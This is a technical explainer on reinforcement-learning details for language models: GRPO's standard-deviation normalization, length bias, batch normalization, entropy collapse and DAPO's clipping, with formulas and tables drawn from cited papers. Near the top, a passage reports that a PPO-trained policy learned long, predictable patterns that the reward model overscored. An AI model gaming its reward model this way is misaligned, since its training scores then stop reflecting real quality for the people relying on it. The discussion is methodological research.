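GRPO removed PPO's critic but still divides advantages by a standard deviation. In games and robotics, this kept rewards and updates at a similar size across very different tasks. A language model usually trains on scores from a single reward model or answer checker, so this reason mostly disappears. The choice of responses used to compute the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much weight each question gets in training.

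### Reward scaling in control

The reward scaling in Baselines divides each robot reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of past rewards:

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad r'_t = \frac{r_t}{\text{std}(S)}$$

The sum covers past rewards, while the return the critic predicts covers future ones, but the two usually have a similar spread. Dividing rewards by the sum's spread therefore gives the critic targets of a similar size whether a robot earns about 1 point per step or about 100. Without this division, the critic for the higher-scoring robot would start with errors and gradients about 100 times as large, leaving little room for the policy's gradients under the limit that the critic and policy share.

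Baselines does not subtract the mean reward, because that would change the task. A robot that earns 1 point for every step it stays upright would instead earn about 0 per step and lose nothing by falling.

In RLHF, every score comes from the same reward model, so the divisor used to normalize the scores is nearly constant, and whitening the advantages cancels a constant factor anyway. The scale of the scores still matters relative to the KL penalty, because halving the scores before subtracting the penalty has the same effect on the policy as doubling β.

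### Clipping and whitening rewards in RLHF

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested these practices on a 7B Chinese dialogue model in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. With ordinary PPO, the reward rose steadily, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the responses better. The policy had learned long, predictable patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

Reward scaling made no difference to this pattern. Zheng and colleagues contrasted their result with the robot experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, in which PPO needed reward scaling to reach its highest scores. They had more success when they also subtracted the mean and clipped the result:

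$$\tilde{R} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{R - \mu}{\sigma},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

One limit they tried was δ = 0.3. If the normalized scores are normally distributed, about 76% of them fall outside this range and are clipped to 0.3 or −0.3. The policy then learns little about how good a response is, as with Atari's sign-clipped rewards. But a response with an extremely high score gets no more reward than one slightly above average, so the policy gains less from exploiting the reward model. Division alone had not helped, so clipping probably caused most of the improvement.

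Clipping seems to have delayed the collapse rather than prevented it. At δ = 0.3, the warning signs still rose slowly, and only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy kept long runs stable. The researchers' final recipe, PPO-max, normalizes and clips the rewards using running statistics, then subtracts a KL penalty. Strictly clipping the advantages had a similar effect, but the researchers recommended clipping the rewards. They ran most of these tests on a subset of their data and stopped once a trend was clear, so the results are better evidence of stability than of the final model's quality.

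*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), from Hugging Face and other institutions, tested the reward whitening in OpenAI's 2019 code. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 chose them less often. Among summaries of similar length, whitening made little difference.

A likely cause of the shorter summaries is the constant μ(1 − 1/σ) that this whitening adds to every token's reward. If every summary in a batch has 40 tokens and a score of 2, then without the KL terms, μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.312. Whitening raises the score to 6.4 and subtracts 0.11 at every token, so ten more tokens reduce the total reward by 1.1, about a sixth of the whitened score. The researchers had set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero, so μ would become positive once the policy's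 summaries scored higher.

### How group normalization reweights questions

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_g}, \qquad \sigma_g = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(R_j - \bar{R})^2}$$

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, σ<sub>g</sub> is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct responses. The table compares three questions with eight responses each.

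| | 4 of 8 correct | 1 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 0.500 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| Correct response, no division | +0.500 | +0.875 | +0.125 |
| Wrong response, no division | −0.500 | −0.125 | −0.875 |
| Correct response, with division | +1.000 | +2.646 | +0.378 |
| Wrong response, with division | −1.000 | −0.378 | −2.646 |
| Sum of squared advantages, no division | 2.000 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
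| Sum of squared advantages, with division | 8.000 | 8.000 | 8.000 |

Division doubles the advantages for the first question and roughly triples them for the other two, so the other two gain 51% in weight relative to the first. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on language models that make recommendations, gives this as the largest possible shift for eight responses with binary rewards. For *K* responses, the largest shift is a factor of *K*/(2√(*K* − 1)), which is 2.1 for 16 responses and 4.0 for 64.

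The reweighting also changes what training maximizes. Let *p* now be the policy's true success rate on a question. Without division, the expected gradient for that question is ∇*p*, up to a constant factor. With division and a large group, it is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

Training therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √*p* over the questions instead of average accuracy. By this measure, an improvement from 1% to 11% counts about 2.4 times as much as one from 45% to 55%. Extra weight on hard questions might be desirable, but the formula is symmetric, so an improvement from 89% to 99% gets the same extra weight.

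As training succeeds, more groups resemble the last column of the table. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as accuracy rises under GRPO, most advantages shrink towards zero, while failures become rarer and get larger negative advantages. A single failure among *K* responses gets an advantage of −√(*K* − 1), which is −3.9 for 16 responses and −7.9 for 64. Without division by the standard deviation, it would never go below −1.

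### Small differences in continuous rewards

With binary rewards, a group that contains both correct and wrong answers always has a substantial standard deviation, but with continuous rewards the standard deviation can be arbitrarily small. If seven responses score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the advantages are −0.378 and +2.646, the same as for seven wrong answers and one correct one. The difference of 0.01 may just be noise in the reward.

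*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* discusses rewards estimated from a limited number of people's answers. When the differences within a group are as small as the estimation error, dividing by the group's standard deviation produces full-size advantages whose signs depend on which people happened to respond. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation keeps the advantages small. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.3, the response that scored 0.71 would get an advantage of only 0.03.

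For this reason, some developers omit the division when their rewards are continuous. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence in its answers and rewards it when that confidence is accurate. It subtracts the group mean but does not divide, because division could turn small differences in reward into extreme updates.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) tests GRPO on simulated control tasks, starting each group of rollouts from the same state. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation changed the mean score by at most 0.003, except on Pendulum with 25-step rollouts, where GRPO did worse with division. In Pendulum with 200-step rollouts and in HalfCheetah, the 95th percentile of the groups' standard deviations was about three times the 5th, so division changed the groups' relative weights little. According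 to the paper, division gives equal weight to starting states whose returns barely vary and those with the most to learn.

### Response length

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected to both divisions in GRPO's objective. They called the reweighting of questions a difficulty bias and also identified a length bias, which comes from averaging the loss within each response before averaging over the group.

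This averaging spreads a response's advantage over its tokens. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token wrong answer with the same advantage. Among correct answers, each token of a shorter one gets a larger reward. The policy therefore learns to prefer short correct answers and long wrong ones.

The bias is another possible explanation for why R1-Zero's responses grew longer, which many researchers had interpreted as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues also found that some solutions from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, already contained self-reflection. In R1-Zero, more self-reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

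"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" (2025) introduces Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that no longer divides by response length or by the group's standard deviation. In the paper's experiments, this stopped wrong answers from growing longer and maintained reasoning performance. A 7B model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, a record for a model of that size. The record is weak evidence for the change in the loss, because 43.3% is only 13 of 30 questions and the training recipe also included a carefully chosen base model, prompt format and set of problems.

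*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same length bias. In its experiment with a related fine-tuning method, training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. This supports the idea that the weak penalty on long wrong answers contributes to the growth in output length.

DAPO, another 2025 modification of GRPO, which Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* discusses alongside Dr. GRPO, averages over all the tokens in the group at once:

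$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\, A_i\big)$$

The table shows how much each token counts in a group of two responses. The last row uses an arbitrary constant of 2,000 tokens.

| Loss | Each token of a 100-token response | Each token of a 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each response (GRPO) | 0.00500 | 0.00050 |
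| Average over all tokens (DAPO) | 0.00091 | 0.00091 |
| Sum divided by a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

Averaging over all tokens removes the length bias within a group, but tokens still count less in groups with longer responses. Dividing by a constant removes both biases but makes updates larger when responses are long.

GRPO's length bias did not come from control. Baselines averages its loss over a minibatch of individual steps from many points in the rollouts, so every step counts equally, however long its episode. Liu and colleagues found that all the popular open-source PPO implementations for language models that they examined already divided the loss by response length before GRPO appeared. They suspect that the practice came from pretraining code. Pretraining packs text into sequences of a fixed length, so averaging within a sequence gives every token the same weight.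 Averaging this way introduces a bias when responses vary in length.

### Normalizing over the whole batch

Another way to avoid reweighting questions is to divide every advantage by the same number. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, returned to the control practice of normalizing advantages over many rollouts from different situations. Their main method needs only one response per prompt, and normalizes with the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. For harder reasoning tasks, they first subtract each group's mean:

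$$A'_i = R_i - \bar{R}_{\text{group}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{A'_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A')}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A')}$$

If all groups are the same size, the batch mean of *A'* is already zero, so this version only divides every advantage by the same number and gives questions the same relative weights as Dr. GRPO. Unlike Dr. GRPO, it keeps the updates from shrinking as more groups become uniformly correct, because the batch's standard deviation falls too, though Adam already does much of this.

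Hu and colleagues argue that the group's standard deviation also biases the advantages, because each response affects its own divisor. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with variance σ², and let ε<sub>i</sub> be the amount by which response *i* exceeds the true average. The expected squared divisor is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_g^2 \mid \epsilon_i] = \frac{(K-1)^2}{K^2}\sigma^2 + \frac{K-1}{K^2}\epsilon_i^2$$

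With eight responses per group and σ = 1, the expected variance of the group's rewards is 0.77 when a given response is average and 1.75 when it is three standard deviations above average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore shrinks the advantages of exceptional responses the most. The effect fades as the number of responses grows, which is a reason to use the standard deviation of the whole batch instead.

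They also warn that advantages explode when all the responses in a group have similar scores. This overstates the problem, because no advantage in a group of *K* responses can exceed √(*K* − 1), which is 2.65 for eight responses. The danger is that trivial differences in score produce advantages of ordinary size.

The table compares GRPO with versions of REINFORCE++ in their experiments.

| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
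|---|---|---|
| Chat questions (Arena-Hard), 8B model | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Logic puzzles, average over difficulty levels | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| MATH-500, after training on MATH | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| AIME 2024, after training on MATH | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| AMC 2023, after training on MATH | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average of five competitions | 22.6 | 24.1 |

On the chat questions, REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt tied with GRPO using four, which suggests that groups of responses are unnecessary for this kind of task. GRPO's KL divergence also rose faster. GRPO was competitive on easy logic puzzles but did worse on those with four or more characters.

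REINFORCE++'s lead over GRPO on mathematics with tools is less convincing. About 70% of it comes from one competition, AIME 2025, and GRPO did slightly better on AIME 2024. REINFORCE++ also used a different KL penalty in this test, so normalization may not explain the whole difference. PPO scored 21.9 on the same test.

The largest gap between GRPO and REINFORCE++ came from an extreme test, training on only 30 questions from AIME 2024. GRPO reached 95% on these questions but 0% on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per question, the reported AIME 2025 scores were 0.4 for GRPO and 40.0 for REINFORCE++. This suggests that batch normalization slows memorization, but few developers would train on so little data.

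Hu and colleagues cite three later papers in support of batch normalization. They report that Lite PPO subtracts the group mean, divides by the batch's standard deviation and uses a token-averaged loss, and that the batch's standard deviation was more stable than the group's in its experiments. They present this result as independent confirmation, but Jian Hu also co-wrote the Lite PPO paper. ScaleRL compared group and batch normalization in ablations at a scale of 16,000 GPU-hours and found batch normalization only "slightly superior" in efficiency and final performance. In DLER, which cuts off long responses to control their length, accuracy declined with group normalization but remained stable with batch normalization.

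### The case for group normalization

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each question a suitable step size. Gradient methods can safely take larger steps where the objective curves less. For a simplified policy, they proved that the curvature of a question's success rate is at most proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of its reward. This bound is about 25 times lower for a question with a 1% success rate than for one with a 50% rate, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the step about five times larger for the 1% question.

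Their proof gives GRPO a better convergence bound than the undivided gradient if

$$\frac{5}{2} \times \text{average standard deviation within a question} < 1$$

The average standard deviation must therefore be below 0.4. A question's standard deviation is below 0.4 if the policy solves it less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. A set of questions that the policy solves half the time has an average of 0.5, which is too high. The proof also assumes exact gradients, one correct response per question and no interaction between the updates for different questions.

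Ge and colleagues compared group division, batch division and no division on GSM8K and MATH. With a 1.5B model, group division did best, mainly in the middle of training, when the variances of different questions had diverged. With a 7B model, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. These results conflict with the claim in *REINFORCE++* that batch statistics are better, though neither paper found large differences on ordinary mathematics training.

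*SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, concludes on theoretical grounds that dividing by a different number for each question breaks the method's convergence guarantee, while dividing by a single number for the whole batch preserves it because the best policy doesn't change.

The disagreement depends on whether a model can improve on each question without getting worse at others. If it can, the weights affect only how fast it learns each question, and perfect accuracy is the best result under any weighting. If an update for one question harms performance on another, the weights determine which question the model improves on at the other's expense. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different questions were nearly independent early in training but became more entangled later, around the time the benefit of group division stopped growing.

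They also tested a method that avoids the trade-off, called IS-GRPO. It chooses questions with probability proportional to their standard deviation and then divides by that standard deviation. For question *i*, with standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub> and success rate *p<sub>i</sub>*, the two factors cancel on average:

$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \cdot \frac{\nabla p_i}{\sigma_i} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\sum_i \nabla p_i$$

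Each update still uses a step size suited to its question, but the average update again points towards higher overall accuracy. IS-GRPO remained slightly ahead with the 7B model. It also uses less computation on questions that the policy always or never solves, but it needs a current estimate of each question's standard deviation to choose questions.

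## From entropy bonuses to entropy collapse, 2016–2026

When a policy loses its randomness, it writes nearly the same response every time. Groups with identical scores then become common, and GRPO learns nothing from them. In games, researchers guarded against this loss of randomness with an entropy bonus, but OpenAI left the bonus out of its first language-model system. The problem returned when developers began training reasoning models for thousands of steps, and the bonus used in games proved hard to apply to text.

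### The bonus in games and robotics

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are in a given state:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The quantity *e<sup>H</sup>* is easier to picture because it is the number of equally likely actions that would have the same entropy.

| Probabilities of four actions | Entropy *H* | *e<sup>H</sup>* |
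|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.386 | 4.0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.940 | 2.6 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.168 | 1.2 |

The entropy bonus in the PPO paper came from earlier work, including *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), which introduced A3C, an algorithm that trains one policy on many copies of a game in parallel. Policy gradient methods learn only from the actions the policy samples, so a policy that settles early on a mediocre action may never try a better one. Mnih and colleagues reported that adding the policy's entropy to the objective improved exploration by discouraging this early settling, but they gave no figures for training without the bonus. They credited the idea to a 1991 paper by Ronald Williams and Jing Peng.

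A3C weighted its entropy bonus by 0.01 for Atari and a car-racing simulator, and by 0.0001 for robots. A robot's policy samples each force from a normal distribution, whose entropy depends only on its standard deviation, so the bonus rewards a wider spread of forces. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues kept 0.01 for Atari and used no bonus in their standard robot tests.

Later experiments supported both choices. In a large study of robot tasks, Andrychowicz and colleagues found no significant benefit from entropy bonuses, apart from a small gain on HalfCheetah. They suspected that careful initialization of the policy already provided enough exploration. For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues found that an entropy coefficient of 0.01 worked best early in training, and that the agent still learned without a bonus, though less well.

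### Why early RLHF left the bonus out

Unlike an untrained Atari policy, GPT-2 already wrote varied and mostly sensible continuations, so sampling from it gave PPO both good and bad responses to compare. The main risk was losing this variety, and the KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used limited the loss. Writing out the KL divergence at one token shows why:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\big]$$

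Subtracting β times this divergence adds an entropy bonus, β*H*(π), to the objective. It also adds a reward for choosing tokens that have high probability under the reference model.

An entropy bonus on its own lacks this second part. If *N* is the number of possible actions,

$$H(\pi) = \log N - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform})$$

so the bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model picks every action with equal probability. In Atari that reference is harmless, because the policy starts close to it. For a language model, it is a stream of random tokens. The maximum entropy is log 18 ≈ 2.9 nats for an Atari game and log 100,000 ≈ 11.5 nats for a typical vocabulary.

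The larger vocabulary also changes which behaviour gets the largest entropy bonus. If a policy gives 99% of the probability to its best action, its entropy depends on how it spreads the other 1% over the remaining actions.

| Where the remaining 1% goes | Entropy |
|---|---|
| One plausible alternative | 0.056 |
| Evenly over 17 other joystick actions | 0.084 |
| Evenly over 99,999 other tokens | 0.171 |

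In a language model, spreading 1% of the probability over the whole vocabulary gives three times the entropy bonus of putting it on one sensible alternative. One random joystick movement in 100 steps rarely matters in a game, but at the same rate a 1,000-token response would contain about ten random tokens.

In a simplified one-step choice, the policy that maximizes expected reward plus the entropy bonus *cH* gives each action a probability proportional to *e*<sup>reward/*c*</sup>. If *c* = 0.01 and one action is worth 0.05 more than every other, that action is *e*<sup>5</sup> ≈ 148 times as likely as any single alternative. The policy chooses it 90% of the time when there are 18 actions, but only 0.15% of the time when there are 100,000 tokens to choose from. A real training run starts far from this optimum and may never reach it, but the bonus always pushes the policy in that direction.

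### Entropy collapse in reasoning training

Developers who use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on answers that a program can check, often drop the KL penalty and the entropy bonus it contains. Yu, Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty in *DAPO* (2025) because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. He, Liu and colleagues tested a small penalty, with β = 0.001, in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy almost all the way back to the reference model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving.

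Without further precautions, entropy often falls close to zero early in training. Yu and colleagues saw this with both PPO and GRPO, and in some groups the responses became nearly identical. Their first GRPO run reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same 32-billion-parameter base model. They blamed several problems for the gap, including entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe collapse to worse calibration, meaning the model's confidence is a poorer guide to its accuracy.

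The sampling temperature affects how much entropy a run starts with. In experiments by He and colleagues, entropy at a temperature of 0.6 was either very low from the start or near zero within about 100 steps, and learning eventually stalled. At 1.0, accuracy was lower at first but improved more in the end.

When He and colleagues took one gradient step per batch, collecting more varied data hardly affected entropy. They tried 4 to 16 responses per question and 16 to 64 questions per batch. Taking several steps per batch made entropy fall much faster.

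### Why updates lower entropy

Suppose an update changes the logit of each token *a* by δ<sub>a</sub>. The derivative of entropy with respect to a logit is −π<sub>a</sub>(log π<sub>a</sub> + *H*), so for a small update

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a\,(\log \pi_a + H)\,\delta_a = -\text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi_a,\ \delta_a\big)$$

If each logit changes in proportion to the token's advantage, with step size η, this becomes

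$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi_a,\ A_a\big)$$

Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when unlikely tokens do. The table shows the update for a made-up choice among three tokens, with η = 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.613 |
| After advantages of +0.1, −0.4 and −0.4 | 86.8% | 9.9% | 3.3% | 0.464 |
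| After advantages of −0.1, +0.4 and +0.4 | 70.8% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 0.768 |

The formula predicts changes of −0.156 and +0.156, close to the actual changes of −0.149 and +0.155.

A pretrained model's likely tokens are usually good ones, so the covariance between log-probability and advantage tends to be positive and entropy falls. An Atari policy starts out almost uniform, with nearly equal log-probabilities, so the covariance is close to zero whatever the advantages are, and entropy must fall more slowly at first. Part of the fall in a language model's entropy is successful learning, because a model that has found the right answer should be more certain. The fall is harmful if the model becomes certain before it has tried a better answer.

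*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* credits this explanation to work by Liu and by Cui and colleagues, but finds only weak correlations between the covariance and actual changes in entropy. One possible reason is that the theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language-model training normally uses Adam. The formula predicts well whether an update will raise or lower entropy, but predicts the size of the change poorly.

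### The fitted relation between entropy and reward

Cui and colleagues (2025) also fitted a curve to the entropy *H* and performance *R* of models during training. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) gives it as

$$R = -a\, e^{H} + b$$

where *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Performance rises in a straight line as *e<sup>H</sup>*, the effective number of choices, falls. Once entropy reaches zero, *R* can go no higher than *b* − *a*. With invented values of *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7, for example, accuracy is 37% at 0.5 nats and 48% at 0.1 nats, and the limit is 50%. A developer who saw entropy reach 0.1 early in such a run could conclude that most of the possible improvement was over.

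The curve describes a correlation within a run, not a causal law. If lower entropy caused higher accuracy, anything that made entropy fall faster would help, but He and colleagues found that the runs whose entropy collapsed fastest generally had worse test results. After changing the clipping, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy improved as entropy slowly rose, whereas the curve would predict falling accuracy. Changing the algorithm can therefore change the curve. A more cautious reading is that entropy and accuracy both change over an ordinary run, and the constants describe how they changed for that model and data.

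### DAPO's higher upper clip bound

Because PPO clips a ratio of probabilities, it restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. With ε = 0.2, a token at 1% reaches the upper bound at 1.2%. A token at 90% would reach it only at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising. Yu and colleagues found that the tokens that reached the upper bound had an average probability below 20%.

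According to the covariance formula, raising the probability of an unlikely token usually increases entropy, while raising that of a likely token reduces it. The upper bound therefore mainly blocks updates that would keep the policy varied. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* sorts updates similarly, by whether the token's probability was high or low and whether it rose or fell.

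DAPO's "Clip-Higher" uses separate limits for the two directions:

$$\text{clip}\big(\rho_t,\ 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\big), \qquad \epsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2,\quad \epsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$$

The token at 1% can now rise to 1.28% before its gradient disappears. These increases compound, so if every batch raised the token exactly to the bound, it would pass 50% after 16 batches instead of the 22 needed under the old limit. Yu and colleagues left the lower bound unchanged because loosening it would let training push unlikely tokens towards zero and reduce variety again.

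The change raised entropy and produced more diverse responses. Its measured effect on accuracy was smaller.

| Version, each including the changes above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Leave truncated responses out of the loss | 36% |
| Clip-Higher | 38% |
| Gradual penalty for very long responses | 41% |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 42% |
| Replace groups that are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

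Clip-Higher accounted for 2 of the 20 points gained. The contest has only 30 questions, although each score is an average over 32 attempts, and adding the changes in a different order might have given a different figure. The largest gain came from replacing groups in which every answer received the same score, which directly addresses a consequence of entropy collapse.

He et al. tested the same idea on a 7B model that had already learned long reasoning, with four gradient steps per batch. Upper limits of 0.25 and 0.265 slowed the collapse and improved test results. At DAPO's value of 0.28, entropy rose sharply and results did not improve. The method worked for both groups, but only within a narrow range of limits that depended on the model and task.

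### Adaptive entropy bonuses

He and colleagues also tried a plain bonus with five fixed coefficients, starting from a partly trained 7B model.

| Coefficient | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Fell steadily towards zero |
| 0.0005 | Eventually rose sharply, and the model collapsed |
| 0.001 | The same, but sooner |
| 0.005 | Sooner still |
| 0.01 | Rose fastest |

None of the coefficients kept entropy stable, and the standard Atari value was the worst. A coefficient that worked on one dataset could also fail on another. With a coefficient of 0.001 and all other settings the same, entropy fell throughout training on one set of math problems and rose throughout training on another. The researchers suspected that computing entropy over the whole vocabulary raised the probability of many unintended tokens, as the 1% example above suggests.

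Plain entropy bonuses can still help. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a coefficient of 0.005 slowed the collapse more than 0.001 did and gave better test results. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO for LLM Reasoning Enhancement* (2025) also uses one to make groups less likely to be all correct or all wrong.

For their final models, He and colleagues adjusted the coefficient automatically, much as Ziegler and colleagues had adjusted the KL coefficient in 2019. If *e<sub>k</sub>* is the entropy at step *k*, the rule is

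$$c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + 0.005 & \text{if } e_k < 0.2 \\ c_k - 0.005 & \text{if } e_k > 0.2 \end{cases} \qquad \alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } e_k \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *c* starts at zero and α<sub>k</sub> is the coefficient that the loss actually uses. Suppose entropy is 0.18, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.19 at the first five steps. The coefficients are then 0, 0.005, 0.010, 0 and 0.010. The bonus grows while entropy is too low and switches off as soon as it passes the target. A value of 0.01 is therefore much safer here than as a fixed coefficient, which would continue to push entropy up.

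They also left out groups whose responses all had the same score, because these would still add to the entropy bonus. As more groups became uniform, the bonus would gain weight relative to the reward and could destabilize training.

The adaptive rule generally kept entropy above 0.2 during training of a 7B mathematics model. In a separate test with four gradient steps per batch, it prevented collapse and improved results, but entropy became unstable. He and colleagues recommend it only with one or two steps per batch. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compares a similar adaptive bonus with DAPO's clipping and other remedies. All reduced the collapse to some degree. The adaptive bonus was the most flexible, but its target entropy is another sensitive setting to tune.

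### Remedies that select tokens

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that act only on the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. A token makes a large positive contribution to the covariance between log-probability and advantage if both are well above average. Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the policy update, while KL-Cov keeps them but penalizes their divergence from the policy that generated the batch. In the settings given in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), KL-Cov applies a penalty with a coefficient of 1 to the top 0.02% of tokens, or 200 in a batch of a million. Neither method maximizes entropy over the vocabulary, so neither rewards random tokens.

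Another approach is to give more weight to tokens that the model chose when it was uncertain. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that words which guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", have higher entropy than other words. Self-checking and correction also tend to occur where entropy is high. The method adds a term based on entropy to each sampled token's advantage:

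$$A'_t = A_t + \psi(H_t)$$

Training treats ψ(*H<sub>t</sub>*) as a constant, so the term contributes no gradient that would raise entropy directly. Where the policy is uncertain, it only increases the reward for good tokens and reduces the penalty for bad ones. A cap on its size prevents it from reversing the direction of the update. A nonsense token gets no extra probability unless the policy samples it. The method is closer to a change in credit assignment than to the entropy bonus used in Atari, although it serves the same purpose.

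According to *PEAR* (2025), Wang and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of RLVR to the minority of high-entropy tokens. If so, training could focus on these tokens, and the others would need little adjustment.

### When low entropy is harmless

Most of the evidence that entropy collapse hurts performance comes from comparisons in which something else also changed. For example, taking more gradient steps per batch lowers entropy but also makes the data more out of date, which can itself harm training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether entropy has any direct causal effect on performance and cites studies in which training a model to minimize entropy improved its results.

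*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several remedies for entropy collapse on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The remedies' ranking by final score did not match their ranking by entropy, and it changed with model size and the measure of success. Clip-Cov had the highest average over five benchmarks on the 3B model (27.75%), and KL-Cov had the highest on the 7B model (35.72%).

How the 7B models rank on MATH-500 depends on the measure. DAPO had the highest accuracy with greedy decoding, 77.2%. But with 64 attempts per question, KL-Cov solved 94.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 92.6% for DAPO. A developer who needs one reliable answer can therefore accept less variety than one who will sample many answers and pick the best.

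GTPO, another of the methods in the comparison, was the clearest case of low entropy without failure. It drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its final models scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding. Near-zero entropy is therefore compatible with reasonable accuracy, though the loss of entropy may have lowered the scores, since the 7B score was 6 points below DAPO's.

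High entropy is not enough either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated with no clear trend. Another run used Clip-Cov and did well at first, but its response length later collapsed.

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7B model trained with Clip-Cov failed in a different way. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they reached the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every response then failed, so most groups gave no learning signal. Clip-Cov rarely acted on any tokens during this period, and accuracy never recovered.

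## Batch size, repeated passes and clipping in language-model training

Entropy falls faster when training takes several gradient steps on each batch. For robots, Baselines took 320 gradient steps per batch, using every timestep ten times. OpenAI's first language-model code made four passes over each batch, while later recipes mostly make one. These recipes often still take several gradient steps per batch, and those steps determine whether PPO's clipping has any effect.

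### Settings from 2019 to 2026

The table shows how several recipes use each batch of responses. Ziegler and colleagues used a smaller batch for summaries than for continuations. The figures for OpenAI's 2020 summarization project come from Hugging Face's reproduction, which closely followed the original apart from the learning rate. The last row describes the small controlled test in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), a paper on training critics.

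| Recipe | Responses per batch | Minibatches | Passes | Gradient steps per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, continuations (2019) | 1,024 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries (2019) | 512 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI summarization (2020), as reproduced | 512 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 512 | 8, of 64 responses | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeekMath (2024) | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
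| DAPO (2025) | 8,192 | 16, of 512 responses | 1 | 16 |
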